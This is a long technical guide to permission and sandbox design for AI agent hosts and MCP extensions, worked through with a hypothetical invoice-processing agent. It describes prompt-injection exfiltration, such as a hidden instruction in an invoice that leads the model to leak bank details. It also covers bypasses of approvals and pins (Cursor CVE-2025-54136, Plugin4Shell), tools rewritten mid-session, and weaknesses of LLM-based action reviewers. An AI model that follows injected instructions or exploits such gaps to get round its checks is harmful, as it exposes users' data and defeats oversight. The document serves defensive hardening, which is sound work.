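Even an accurate label isn't enough to decide whether to allow a call. `read_invoice` only reads, but it would still have disclosed everyone's salaries in the third call.

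### One tool name, many effects

When a host asks the user to approve a call to an MCP tool, it often offers to "always allow" that tool. *Options, Not Clicks* illustrates the risk with a user who lets an agent search a sales folder for prices and clicks "always allow". The agent later uses the same tool to search the whole home directory, and the host doesn't ask for approval because the tool's name hasn't changed.

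Li, Khabra and colleagues built a program called ConLeash that remembers what kind of call the user approved. It describes each call with four properties: where the data comes from (lᵢ), where it goes (lₒ), whether it is sensitive (τ), and what the call does, such as read, write or delete (E). A new call φ fits within an earlier approval φ′ only if all four properties do:

φ ⊑ φ′ if and only if lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′, lₒ ⊑ lₒ′, τ ⊑ τ′ and E ⊑ E′.

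ConLeash lets an agent make a tool call without asking if the call is no broader than what the user has already approved. For example, if a clerk has approved reading anything in an invoices folder, the agent can read another invoice there, but ConLeash asks before the agent deletes one or reads a file elsewhere. Its prompts offer several scopes, such as one file or the whole folder. Users can also write bans in ordinary language, and later approvals can't override them.

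The researchers tested ConLeash on 984 call sequences based on 13 real servers. A language model wrote the sequences, and the researchers reviewed them. ConLeash let through 98.3% of the calls that didn't require asking the user and caught 99.4% of those that went too far.

They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, with 1,435 calls in total. By their count, 291 of the calls went beyond what the user had approved. "Always allow" caught none of them, and ConLeash caught 278 (95.5%). Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model reviews each call, caught six.

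The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers used ConLeash's definition of a boundary to decide which calls counted. "Always allow" could only score zero, and auto mode checks for dangerous actions, not for calls that go beyond what the user approved earlier. Some of the 291 calls were probably harmless, but in one session an agent that had been working in one project deleted a folder in another, which most users would want to know about.

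In a study of 16 people, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% when they could approve only a whole tool. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. It enforced 45 of the 48 bans that participants wrote. The other three failed because they were worded vaguely, such as "don't touch my photos".

ConLeash uses a language model to work out the four properties, which took an average of 4.69 seconds per call. Applying the rules afterwards took 8.2 milliseconds, the figure emphasised in the paper, but a user would wait for both steps unless the host had classified the call in advance. For invoice-reader, an administrator can avoid the delay by writing the conditions by hand. ConLeash is more useful for general tools with too many possible arguments to list.

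Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the new rule would allow, a sensible safeguard for any lasting approval.

### Servers that don't check who is calling

The host's rules apply only to calls that pass through the host. If another program can contact invoice-reader directly, that program can post entries using the ledger token that the company gave the server.

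*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw called caller identity confusion. After a user logs in once, the server keeps the authorisation and accepts calls from anyone who can reach it, so an attacker doesn't have to steal a password.

The researchers examined 6,137 servers written in Python or JavaScript. Their software traced the code from each tool to sensitive operations, such as running a command, and looked for a check on the caller along the way. When this was unclear from the code, the software ran the tool to see whether the call succeeded. They classified 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. Some had no check at all, and others checked at run time but relied on information that didn't identify the caller. Servers that checked once at start-up and saved the result were much less common.

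Popularity did not indicate safety, since only 35% of servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure, compared with 48% of those with 50 or fewer. The insecure servers included Slack servers that logged in once with a powerful token and then used it for every caller.

The 46.4% figure may overstate the share of servers that attackers could exploit. An attacker has to reach the server, which normally rules out local servers that use only standard input and output, as invoice-reader does. The software also missed 8% to 10% of authorization checks in a test sample, so it may have labelled some secure servers insecure. In a separate review of 87 popular MCP-related projects, the researchers found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

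If the company ran invoice-reader as a shared remote server, each clerk would need a separate token, and the server would have to check it on every call. The protocol's guidance is similar for identifiers that servers hand out, such as a shopping basket number. The server should check the caller each time, because knowing the number shouldn't be enough to use the basket.

A host can create the same confusion internally by letting several agents share one connection to invoice-reader. The server can't tell which agent made each request, so the host has to check.

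### Permitted calls that add up to a leak

Suppose the clerk also lets the model use the publishing extension without asking. A supplier sends an invoice containing a hidden instruction to include other suppliers' bank details in the next report, and the model follows it. The rules allow the model to read invoices and publish reports without asking, so the bank details end up on a public site even though both extensions worked correctly.

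Willison calls the conditions for this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Invoices meet the first two conditions because they are confidential and come from outsiders. According to the Model Context Protocol post, the risk depends on the whole session, since users often combine tools from several servers. A rule about a single tool therefore cannot show that all three conditions are present.

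A host can track where sensitive data goes, a technique called taint tracking. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks*, an agent finds a sensitive file, compresses it and tries to email the archive. ConLeash marks the file as sensitive, gives the archive the same mark, and blocks the email. ConLeash can't determine what an arbitrary program does with data, so it treats all output from such programs as sensitive. This caution can cause many unnecessary prompts.

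Tracking is harder once the data reaches the model, which can rephrase it or mix it with other text. Under a simpler rule, once the model has read an invoice, the host would ask the clerk before any call in the rest of the session that could send data somewhere other than the ledger. The clerk would then see the report before the model published it.

Small calls can also add up. Twenty entries of €499 come to €9,980, yet none triggers the €500 rule. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that depend on earlier calls in the session. These rules can keep a running total below a limit, restrict how often a tool runs within a period, or require approval before it runs.

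These rules are only as reliable as the host's records. The language behind AWS's rules needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, among other things (InfoQ, 2026). The stored history can contain sensitive data, so the company has to decide how long to keep it. In their review, Surapani and colleagues identify limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

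### How carefully people review prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026); an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read some requests more closely than others.

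Anthropic also tested this directly. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline within sessions is a strong reason to ask fewer questions, despite the study's limitations. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing prompts with its own automated reviewer.

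Sandboxing can remove many approval prompts by letting commands run without approval if they stay within set limits on files and network access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Sandboxing doesn't remove the need to approve ledger entries, because their effects reach outside the sandbox.

### People, fixed rules and model reviewers

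Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a review by a language model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a quick check first flags actions that look suspicious, and the model then reviews those again with more careful reasoning. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This makes it less likely that a misled agent's explanations or a malicious document will influence the reviewer to approve an action.

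| Reviewer | Measured errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Approved 86% of the dangerous commands in the tester study | An interruption for every question |
| Fixed rules | No general figure; they miss whatever nobody wrote a rule for | Milliseconds per call, plus the work of writing the rules |
| Auto mode, earlier version | Missed 17% of 52 real harmful actions; blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls | An extra model check on many calls |
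| Auto mode, August 2026 | Missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study | A small number of extra tokens per call |

The 17% is based on only about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For instance, it could take a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

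In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so most of the resistance came from the models.

Fixed rules suit limits that should never depend on judgement, such as which folder `read_invoice` may use. Shell commands vary too much for anyone to list, so a model reviewer suits them better. Claude Code uses both, applying its rules before the reviewer. In auto mode, it ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

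People are still the best choice for a few important decisions, and Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. The clerk can compare a €1,850 entry with the invoice, but auto mode's reviewer can't because it doesn't receive the output of `read_invoice`.

### One session under three policies

The clerk asks the agent to process 40 invoices. The model calls `read_invoice` 40 times and `post_entry` 40 times. Of the entries, 34 are for €500 or less and six are for more. Hidden instructions in one invoice also lead the model to request the linked payroll file, which brings the total to 81 calls.

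| Policy | Prompts | Time at ten seconds each | What happens to the payroll request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every call | 81 | 13.5 minutes | The clerk has to notice it among 80 routine requests |
| "Always allow" each tool after its first call | 2 | 20 seconds | The host sends it to the server without asking |
| The rules for invoice-reader | 6 | 1 minute | The host denies it without asking |

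Asking about every call, which looks like the strictest option, shows the clerk well over 50 prompts. After 50 prompts, the testers caught only one dangerous command in twenty. "Always allow" is the quickest option, but it leaves the payroll file protected only by confinement and lets at least five of the six large entries through unseen.

If the 34 small entries average €200, they add up to €6,800 that nobody has checked. The administrator could have the host show a prompt each time small entries add up to another €2,000. That would add three prompts, for a total of nine, and each new prompt could list the entries since the last one.

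## Updates, changed tools and withdrawn permissions

The reviewer examined invoice-reader 1.0, and the administrator wrote rules for its two tools. The review and the rules may be out of date once the publisher releases a new version or a running server changes its tools. The host has to detect such changes and determine which permissions still apply.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, packages or web addresses, and the median server among those that changed did so for the first time within a day. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so its version numbers can't show whether a server's tools have changed.

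### What to tie each permission to

A host can detect a change only if it recorded what the user approved.

| Permission | What the host records with it | What a mismatch means |
|---|---|---|
| Install | A digest of the installed files | Somebody has replaced the code |
| Build | A digest of the source package | The build would run different code |
| Enable | The file digest, start command, arguments, environment variables and working directory | The host would start something else |
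| Network | The scheme, host and port of each destination | The extension wants to contact a new address |
| Call | The host's own identifier for the server, and a hash (another word for digest) of the tool's name, description and schema | The server has rewritten the tool |

*CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reported that the Cursor editor asked users to approve each MCP configuration once and then recorded only its name. Anyone who could edit the project's shared files could get a harmless command approved and later replace it. Cursor would run the new command each time the user opened the project, without asking again.

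MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) lists versions 1.2.4 and below as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, on 29 July 2025. According to Charikov and colleagues, any change to the configuration, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt. This is stricter than necessary, since a host could compare the parsed fields and ignore spacing, but it errs on the side of safety.

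The host needs to compare the file digest as well as the start command, and should compute the digest from the files on disk before each start. If invoice-reader's command is the path of an installed program, an update can replace the program and leave the path unchanged.

### Plugin4Shell

A version label has the same weakness as a name, because the host has to trust that it still leads to the same code. Plugin marketplaces try to solve this by pinning each plugin to a Git commit, an exact snapshot of the code identified by a hash. A reviewer checks that snapshot, and the agent is supposed to install nothing else.

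According to *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 disclosure by the security company AIR, four coding agents requested a plugin's pinned commit but never verified which files they had received. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could make Git supply different code while the agent reported a correct installation.

| Agent | Fixed version |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 |
| Codex | 0.146.0 |
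| GitHub Copilot | None found by 27 September 2026 |
| Gemini CLI | None planned, because Google is retiring it |

These details come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages. GitHub's documentation had described pinned plugins as unaffected by changes in the repository, so a company that read it and reviewed every plugin would still have been exposed. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products.

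*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a small fix, in which the agent compares what it checked out with the pin and stops if they don't match. A marketplace can't fully do this for the agent, because the agent fetches the files itself. The host must check any pin, whether it is a commit, a version number or a line in a lockfile, against the content it received.

Even a correct file digest doesn't cover code that a program loads from elsewhere while running. *MCP-38* describes a server that fetches its main code from an outside website. An attacker takes over the website after the server has passed review. The installed files stay the same, so their digest does too. For invoice-reader, the network permission prevents this attack, since the server can contact only the ledger.

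### Tools that change while the server runs

A server can also add or rewrite tools during a session, without an update. The productivity-suite server did this to attack its users, changing its tool descriptions after three calls. Tools can also change for legitimate reasons. A post on Cursor's forum gives the example of a server that offers only a login tool at first and adds the user's own tools after login.

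Errico, Ngiam and Sojan write in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) that almost all hosts make tools that a server adds later available to the model without asking. If a remote server adds a tool for deleting repositories, the agent can use it immediately. They recommend that the host block an unapproved tool, tell the user it is blocked, and send it to an administrator for review. Without that notice, a user whose agent stops halfway through a task may blame the host and look for a way around it.

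Existing tools can change too. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes an update to Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer. Its command tool originally accepted a command and a time limit. The next version also let the model choose the shell that interprets the command, so a rule written for one shell no longer reliably described what could run.

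Invoice-reader could have a similar problem. If an update gave `post_entry` an optional `currency` argument, the rule that allows entries up to €500 would also allow entries up to 500 in any other currency.

Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight products, including development kits, host applications and a scanner, to see what happens when an approved tool starts accepting more than before. None of the six whose behavior they could determine asked for approval again. VS Code, for example, identifies a tool by a label based on its name, so an earlier approval still applies after the change.

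A host can't rely on servers to announce changes. In the current Model Context Protocol, a host receives these notices only if it opens a channel for them, according to the protocol's developer documentation. Even then, a dishonest server can decline to send any. Servers also state how long a tool list should stay fresh, but the protocol's *TTL for list results* calls this an estimate, and a server may change the list sooner.

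The host controls what reaches the model, so it can keep showing the approved description and checking calls against the approved schema until someone accepts the new ones. If it fetches a new list of tools, it should compare each tool with the stored hash before passing anything to the model. A prototype by Ameur and colleagues does something similar, hiding suspended tools from the model and refusing calls to them.

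### How often to ask again

Asking about every changed hash is safe but could produce a lot of questions. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when a new schema lets the model do something the old one didn't. Let S be the old schema and S′ the new one, and let K be the arguments that could affect what the tool is able to do. π_K[S] is the set of all combinations of values that those arguments can take under S, with "left out" counted as a value. The approval carries over without a question if

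π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S].

Lowering the maximum amount that `post_entry` accepts satisfies this condition, but adding a `currency` argument violates it because the old schema only allowed calls without it. K includes every argument by default, so a publisher gains nothing by giving a dangerous argument a harmless name.

They compared this rule with simpler ones on 604 releases of 39 server packages, published over 21 months.

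| When the host asks about an existing tool | Questions |
|---|---|
| The description or schema changes in any way | 2,004 |
| The schema changes in any way | 1,197 |
| The new schema allows something the old one didn't | 645 |
| The new schema would reject some calls the old one accepted | 617 |

Every rule would also have required approval for 907 newly added tools. The last rule in the table checks whether an update is "backward compatible", meaning that old calls still work. It is about as burdensome as the proposed rule, but it is the wrong test for permissions because 412 of the 580 compatible changes let the model do something new, although many of these were probably harmless. The researchers confirmed at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument controlling something consequential, such as where data goes. Most of these came from a few servers.

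The proposed rule ignores tool descriptions, which a dishonest publisher can use to give the model instructions. It also can't detect when a server changes its behavior but keeps the same schema. In the researchers' staged tests, none of the rules they tried detected that kind of change.

For a local extension, the file digest changes with any update to the installed code, regardless of the schema. The schema rule is therefore most useful for remote servers and for changes during a session. A host can also group its questions into one screen per update, listing everything that has changed since the last screen. The 39 packages went through 565 updates in the sample, so even the strictest rule would have produced at most 565 screens. An administrator could review the altered descriptions and leave the clerk only the changes that affect the clerk's work.

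### Remote servers and attested admission

If invoice-reader ran on its publisher's computers, the host would have no files to hash, but it could still tie permissions to the server's exact address and to hashes of its tool definitions.

The address needs checking because servers move. Kraishan found that 370 servers, 4.2% of those with more than one version, had switched to a different hostname while keeping their name in the registry. Most had probably changed hosting companies, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish that from a takeover. Kraishan recommends asking for consent again whenever the hostname changes, which seems right, since the user's data would go to a different machine.

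Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a way to check who operates a server. Metere designed it so that an agent called Enclawed could use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers without getting every tool they offer. It has three parts:

- **A signed clearance.** The operator publishes a short signed document naming the server and the most sensitive kind of data it may handle. Before using the server, the host checks the signature against keys it already trusts. It also checks that the signer may vouch for that level of data, that the level is high enough, and that the document is valid for this address if it lists any.
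- **A closed tool list.** The host keeps its own list of permitted tools for each server. It refuses any other tool before sending anything, even if the server advertises it.
- **An audit record.** The host logs each decision, and every entry includes a hash of the one before it, so an auditor can tell if somebody has altered or removed an entry.

All 48 of Metere's tests passed. In a larger trial, a language model generated 27,025 different tool names intended to slip past the list and 14,378 forged clearances, and the system refused them all. The large number of attempts adds little evidence, because the host compares names exactly and nobody can feasibly forge the signature without the key. The smaller, hand-checked tests were more informative because they exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a clearance copied from one address to another.

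In this design, a clearance has no expiry date, and the host can't check online whether somebody has revoked it. Google's servers don't publish a clearance, so Enclawed relies on a signed extension on the user's side for the case that prompted the work. The closed list contains only names, so a permitted tool stays on the list even if the server rewrites it. Metere leaves such changes to a separate monitor and doesn't try to stop a server from misusing the tools it is allowed to offer.

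A signature identifies who vouched for a server but doesn't stop the code running there from changing. For a remote invoice-reader, the company should combine the clearance with tool hashes and a token that limits access to the ledger, and still assume that the program could change at any time.

### Which permissions a change should suspend

A suspended permission stays on record but has no effect until someone confirms it. After a change, it is better to suspend only the permissions the change affects. Suspending all of them every time would be simpler, but it would interrupt the clerk over details and teach them to approve without reading.

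| Change | Suspend | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | Install and enable, for the new version | The old version, with all its permissions |
| New tool | Nothing; the new tool starts without a call permission | All existing tools |
| Altered description | Calls to that tool, unless the host keeps using the approved description | The server and its other tools |
| New destination | Nothing; the host refuses the new address | Connections to approved addresses |
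| New install script | Build, for the new version | The old version |
| New publisher | Everything | Nothing, until a reviewer has looked at the extension again |

If an update changes only code, the network and call permissions can carry over once a reviewer accepts the new version, because they cover the same addresses and tools as before. If a local server's files change outside an update, the host should stop the server because it has no trustworthy old version to keep running.

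A change of publisher needs the strictest treatment, because the user's trust in the old publisher doesn't carry over to the new one. AIR reports that it previously found 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, whose repositories someone else could take over, and the skills would have kept the same names.

According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, Chrome already disables a browser extension if an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, and keeps it disabled until the user accepts. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* (Idrees, 2025), a developer complains that a small bug fix could disable the extension for thousands of users. Someone points out in reply that the update had added an address on the user's own computer (port 3000).

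Chrome was right to detect the new address, but it didn't need to disable the whole extension. A host that handles each permission separately can deny access to that address and let the rest of the extension run.

### Security updates

Pinning a version protects users from a bad update, such as the one to postmark-mcp, but also keeps them on that version even after flaws are found in it. Someone who pins a vulnerable PDF library stays vulnerable until somebody approves the fix.

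Errico and colleagues recommend that companies run a private registry of approved servers, pin every version, and repeat the whole review for each update. This protects well against a publisher who turns malicious. But a full review can delay a security fix by days, and an attacker may use a published flaw within hours.

People who install only the updates labelled as security fixes can miss urgent ones. Charikov and colleagues note that Cursor's release notes for version 1.3 didn't mention the flaw that version fixed. Digital Matters found the same omission with Claude Code 2.1.179, which came out three months before AIR publicly described Plugin4Shell.

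The best compromise depends on what the extension can reach. If an extension has no network access and reads one harmless folder, an administrator could let the host accept code-only updates automatically, because confinement limits what a bad update could do. Invoice-reader can post to the company's accounts, so a person should approve its updates, but the reviewer can focus on what changed since the last version. If the old version has a serious flaw, the host can restrict it until the new one is approved. It might turn off `read_invoice` for invoices from new suppliers, or stop the server if an attacker could exploit the flaw without a tool call.

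### Invoice-reader 1.1

Suppose the publisher releases invoice-reader 1.1. It fixes a flaw in the PDF library that an attacker could exploit with a damaged file, and it adds a tool, `email_report(recipient, text)`, which sends mail through `https://mail.example.org:443`. The company wants the fix quickly but hasn't asked for the email tool.

The host downloads version 1.1 into a new folder, without running any of it, and compares it with version 1.0:

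| What changed | What the host does | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The installed files | Keeps 1.0 in place and sends the differences to the reviewer | Approve after review |
| The PDF library's source code | Asks for a new build permission, although the build command is the same | Build in the sandbox |
| The path in the start command | Shows the new path, with the same arguments and environment variables | Approve |
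| `read_invoice` and `post_entry` | Finds that the hashes match once 1.1 starts | Keep the existing rules |
| `email_report` | Hides it from the model | Refuse |
| `https://mail.example.org:443` | Refuses connections to it | Refuse |

The reviewer runs version 1.1 in confinement, with the mail address blocked, and finds that both old tools work. Because the fix is urgent, the company limits version 1.0 to invoices from known suppliers until the review ends that afternoon. The host then stops version 1.0 and starts version 1.1 with the old network permission.

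Refusing the email tool also has a security benefit. The agent already reads confidential invoices from outsiders, and a way to send email would complete the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

If the clerk later needs to email reports, the host can grant access to the destination and the tool then, with a prompt that shows the recipient and the full text. The host should delete version 1.0 once 1.1 has worked for a few days. Otherwise someone could switch the clerk back to the flawed version, whose digest and permissions are still on record.

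### Withdrawing a permission

Users should be able to withdraw one permission without losing the others, so the host's work depends on which one they withdraw.

| Permission withdrawn | What the host does | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to `post_entry` | Hides the tool and refuses calls to it | Reading invoices |
| Network | Refuses new connections and closes open ones | Reading invoices |
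| Enable | Does all of the above for every tool, stops every process, removes hooks and revokes credentials | Nothing; the files stay on the disk |
| Install | Does all of the above, then deletes the files and every related permission | Nothing |

If the clerk removes invoice-reader completely, the host should first refuse new tool calls and cut off the server's network access. This takes effect almost at once and keeps the server from sending anything out while it shuts down.

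Next, the host stops the processes. If it ends only the program it launched, other programs that the server started can keep running. When an external agent starts its own programs, Grida puts the whole process tree in one confinement domain. The same arrangement lets a host end everything an extension has started, including background monitors, and then check that nothing is still running.

The host then revokes invoice-reader's ledger token. The company has to cancel it at the ledger service, not just delete the local copy, because the server has had the token in memory and could have saved or sent it. Errico and colleagues point out that this is much easier when each user has a separate login. If a whole company shares one token, replacing it means changing every employee's settings, so people may put it off.

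Leftovers can start the extension again or influence the agent later. The host should remove:

- hooks, monitors and entries in the agent's settings that contain start commands;
- the program folder, the data folder that survives updates, and temporary files;
- links to the extension's skills, and its programs in the shell's search path;
- any changes the extension made to standing instructions such as AGENTS.md, after showing them to the user;
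- the extension's stored permissions.

The host can do this reliably only if it recorded what the extension installed and changed. Confinement makes the job much easier, since invoice-reader could write only to one temporary folder. The host should keep its own log of the extension's calls and connections, which the company will need if it later finds that the extension was malicious.

The clerk should also start a new conversation, because removing the extension doesn't erase text already in the model's context. That text may include the extension's tool descriptions and results, along with any instructions hidden in them.

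The host can't stop a program running on a remote server. It can cancel the token, delete the server's entry and send nothing more. The Model Context Protocol (2026) removed protocol-level sessions in July 2026, so the host has none to close. Servers can still issue identifiers for unfinished work, and these may remain usable if the server doesn't check who is calling. The clerk's company can ask the operator to cancel unfinished jobs and delete the invoices it holds, but the company can't verify that the operator has done so.

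## Testing a host, and how current hosts compare

Before the company lets the clerk use a host, the reviewer can use a probe to test whether the host enforces four separate permissions, since a settings screen with four switches doesn't prove that it does. The probe is a harmless extension that tries to contact a test server the reviewer owns and leaves a record whenever its code runs.

Grida lists ten scenarios that a conforming host must be able to demonstrate, one of which covers keeping an extension's permissions separate. The list gives the required results but no procedure, so the reviewer has to write the test steps.

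### Building the probe

The probe is a small npm package with an MCP server, one tool called `ping(label)`, and a session-start hook. Its code can run at six moments:

- when an install script runs;
- when npm runs an implicit build of a tiny native library;
- when the server starts;
- when a session begins and the hook runs;
- when the host asks for the list of tools;
- when the model calls `ping`.

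At each moment, the probe writes a marker file named after that moment and sends the same name to `https://probe-a.example.org:443`. It also tries to connect to a second address, `probe-b`, which the reviewer never approves in the basic test, and to open a decoy file outside its permitted folder. While the server runs, a timer and a small child program that the server starts each repeat the network attempts every 30 seconds. The probe reads no real documents and sends only the marker names.

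The install script has to be a `postinstall` script, because npm skips the implicit build if the package declares an `install` or `preinstall` script. The reviewer should put a second copy of the script and build file in one of the probe's dependencies, because a host that runs `npm install` inside the extension's folder may block one copy and run the other.

A missing marker is ambiguous, since the code may have run but been unable to write the file. The reviewer should first run every part of the probe by hand with no restrictions and confirm that all the markers and network contacts appear. In the real tests, the probe needs one folder it is allowed to write to, and the reviewer should record which processes start.

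### Expected results

The reviewer starts each row with a fresh copy of the probe and no stored permissions.

| Permissions granted | Markers that should appear | Contact with the test server |
|---|---|---|
| Install | None | None |
| Install and build | Install script and implicit build | None |
| Install and enable | Start, session hook and tool listing | None |
| Install, enable and network | Start, session hook and tool listing | `probe-a` only |
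| Install, enable and call | Start, session hook, tool listing and tool call | None |
| Install, enable, network and call | Start, session hook, tool listing and tool call | `probe-a` only |

The probe's attempts to open the decoy file should always fail. If the host needs separate approval before it runs hooks, the hook marker will be missing until the reviewer approves. This isn't a failure, because the host is stricter than the table requires.

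Other differences usually point to a particular fault:

| What the reviewer sees | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| A script or build marker after installation alone | The installer runs package code, so the install permission includes the build permission |
| A start marker after installation alone | Installing also enables the extension, or the installer launches the server to check it |
| Network contact with no network permission | The host doesn't confine the process that made the contact |
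| Contact with `probe-b` | Permission for one address opens others |
| Forbidden contact from the child program only | The host confines the program it launched but not the programs that one starts |
| An opened decoy file | The host doesn't limit which files the process can read |
| A tool call marker after a refusal | The host doesn't enforce the call permission, or another program can reach the server |
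| No start marker after enabling | The host failed to start the probe or blocked its marker folder, so the test has no result yet |

The reviewer should also approve `ping("red")` once, then ask the model to call `ping("blue")`. If the second call runs without another approval request, the host has applied the first approval to the whole tool rather than to one call.

The reviewer can run several more network tests based on Grida's scenarios. One is to make `probe-a` redirect to `probe-b`, whose log should stay empty. On a computer that needs a company proxy, the approved address should work through that proxy, and the host should refuse the other address before sending anything to the proxy. Finally, the reviewer can remove every approved destination for the extensions and the agent's shell and ask the model a simple question. If the model can no longer answer, the host is probably using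 the same list for its own connections.

A host that fails the probe is missing a limit, but one that passes may still allow ways around its limits that the probe doesn't test. For example, this probe doesn't test whether a malicious extension can ask a system service to start a program outside the sandbox.

### Two probes at once

A reviewer can't detect a shared address list by testing one extension, because the list then contains only that extension's addresses. The reviewer should install two copies of the probe under different names, give each its own folder and address, and run them together. Each copy tries to use the other's folder and address, and every attempt should fail.

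Next, the reviewer allows both copies to reach the same address, then withdraws that permission from one. A host that keeps a single shared list of allowed addresses can't pass this test, because it can't remove the address for only one copy. The test is worth repeating a few dozen times while the other copy restarts, since a race condition may cause a fault only occasionally.

Both copies also offer a tool called `ping`. If the reviewer approves `ping` for one copy and the host then runs the other copy's `ping` without asking, the host has stored the approval under the tool's name alone.

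### Withdrawing one permission

With every permission granted and the timer running, the reviewer withdraws the permissions one at a time, restoring each before testing the next.

After the reviewer withdraws the call permission, `ping` should stop working while the timer keeps reaching `probe-a`. If the whole server stops, one switch controls two permissions. After the reviewer withdraws network access, the server should keep running, but the timer should no longer reach `probe-a`, and no data should pass over any connection the probe opened earlier.

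Disabling the probe should stop everything it started, including the child program. The reviewer should wait a few minutes before checking, and should include a background monitor in the probe if the host supports one. Claude Code would fail the monitor test because its plugin monitors run until the session ends.

The last step is to uninstall the probe and reinstall it, which should not restore any of the old permissions. According to Anthropic, a user's choice to enable a Claude Code plugin persists across reinstallation. This is convenient for someone who reinstalls a plugin to repair it, but the enable permission can remain after the files it was granted for are gone.

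### A computer that can't confine extensions

The reviewer should repeat the test on a computer where the host's sandbox can't start. The host should refuse to start the probe and report which limit it couldn't apply. If a start marker appears, the host fails the test, even if it also shows a warning.

Many computers can't run Claude Code's sandbox in their default setup. On Linux, the sandbox depends on a program called bubblewrap, and Anthropic notes that the default security policy in Ubuntu 24.04 and later prevents bubblewrap from creating the isolation it needs. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem, WSL2. If the user has turned the sandbox on but it can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to true makes Claude Code exit instead.

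Claude Code can also run commands outside a working sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request to rerun it outside. An allow rule that matches the command also approves this retry, so a rule written to avoid prompts for a sandboxed command can let it run with full access. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables the retry.

Grida's own desktop application doesn't fully pass this test. On Windows, it withholds the command shell and external agents but still offers its built-in file tools without the outer sandbox it uses on macOS and Linux. Grida calls this "a known nonconformance". The file tools check each request themselves, so an error in their checks could expose files that the outer sandbox would have protected. Customers would benefit if other companies published their gaps this plainly.

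Some hosts offer their own sandbox checks. Anthropic suggests asking Claude to run a few commands that the sandbox should block. Claude has to run them because commands the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox. These checks are quick and useful, but they test shell commands and can't show what happens to an MCP server that the host starts.

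A host update can change the results, so the reviewer should repeat the probe after each update. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* includes a check that Claude Code's sandbox denies access, and the check stops with an error if Claude Code is older than a minimum version.

### Opening a project without typing anything

The reviewer should also put the probe in a project's settings, open the folder, accept the host's prompt to trust it, and then type nothing. The start marker should not appear, because trusting a folder isn't the same as enabling an extension.

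Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) reports on a similar test of Codex and Claude Code. In that test, Codex started a trusted project's local MCP server before the user had entered a prompt, without asking anything further. In Claude Code, a project's environment settings caused a program from the repository to run during start-up. Neither case required a response from the model or approval of a shell command.

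Since version 0.129.0, Codex has recorded a hash of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user reviews it. The hash covers the definition but not the script it names, so someone testing the host can change only the script and see whether the hook still runs. Hashing both would be better.

People often have to trust a folder to get any work done in it, so trusting it may not mean they agreed to all this, even though Datadog advises treating trust like running the project's setup script. Codex already asks a second question about hooks, and there is no obvious reason to ask less about a local server, which can run for the whole session.

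### Three hosts compared

The table uses pages from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, as well as Datadog's result for Codex and VS Code's reference for MCP settings. "Unclear" means that these sources don't settle a point, though other documentation may.

| | Claude Code | Codex | VS Code with GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or version | July and October 2026, up to version 2.1.285 | June and October 2026 | August 2026, for plugins |
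| Does installing also enable? | Yes, by default | Unclear, but each plugin has its own on/off setting | Unclear |
| Do install scripts run? | Unclear; Anthropic's sample start-up hook runs `npm install` | Not for plugins downloaded from npm | Unclear |
| What starts without a further question? | An enabled plugin's servers, hooks and monitors | A trusted project's local servers; hooks wait for review | Unclear |
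| Does the host confine extension processes? | No | Unclear for local servers and hooks | Local servers, if the user turns their sandbox on; unclear for hooks |
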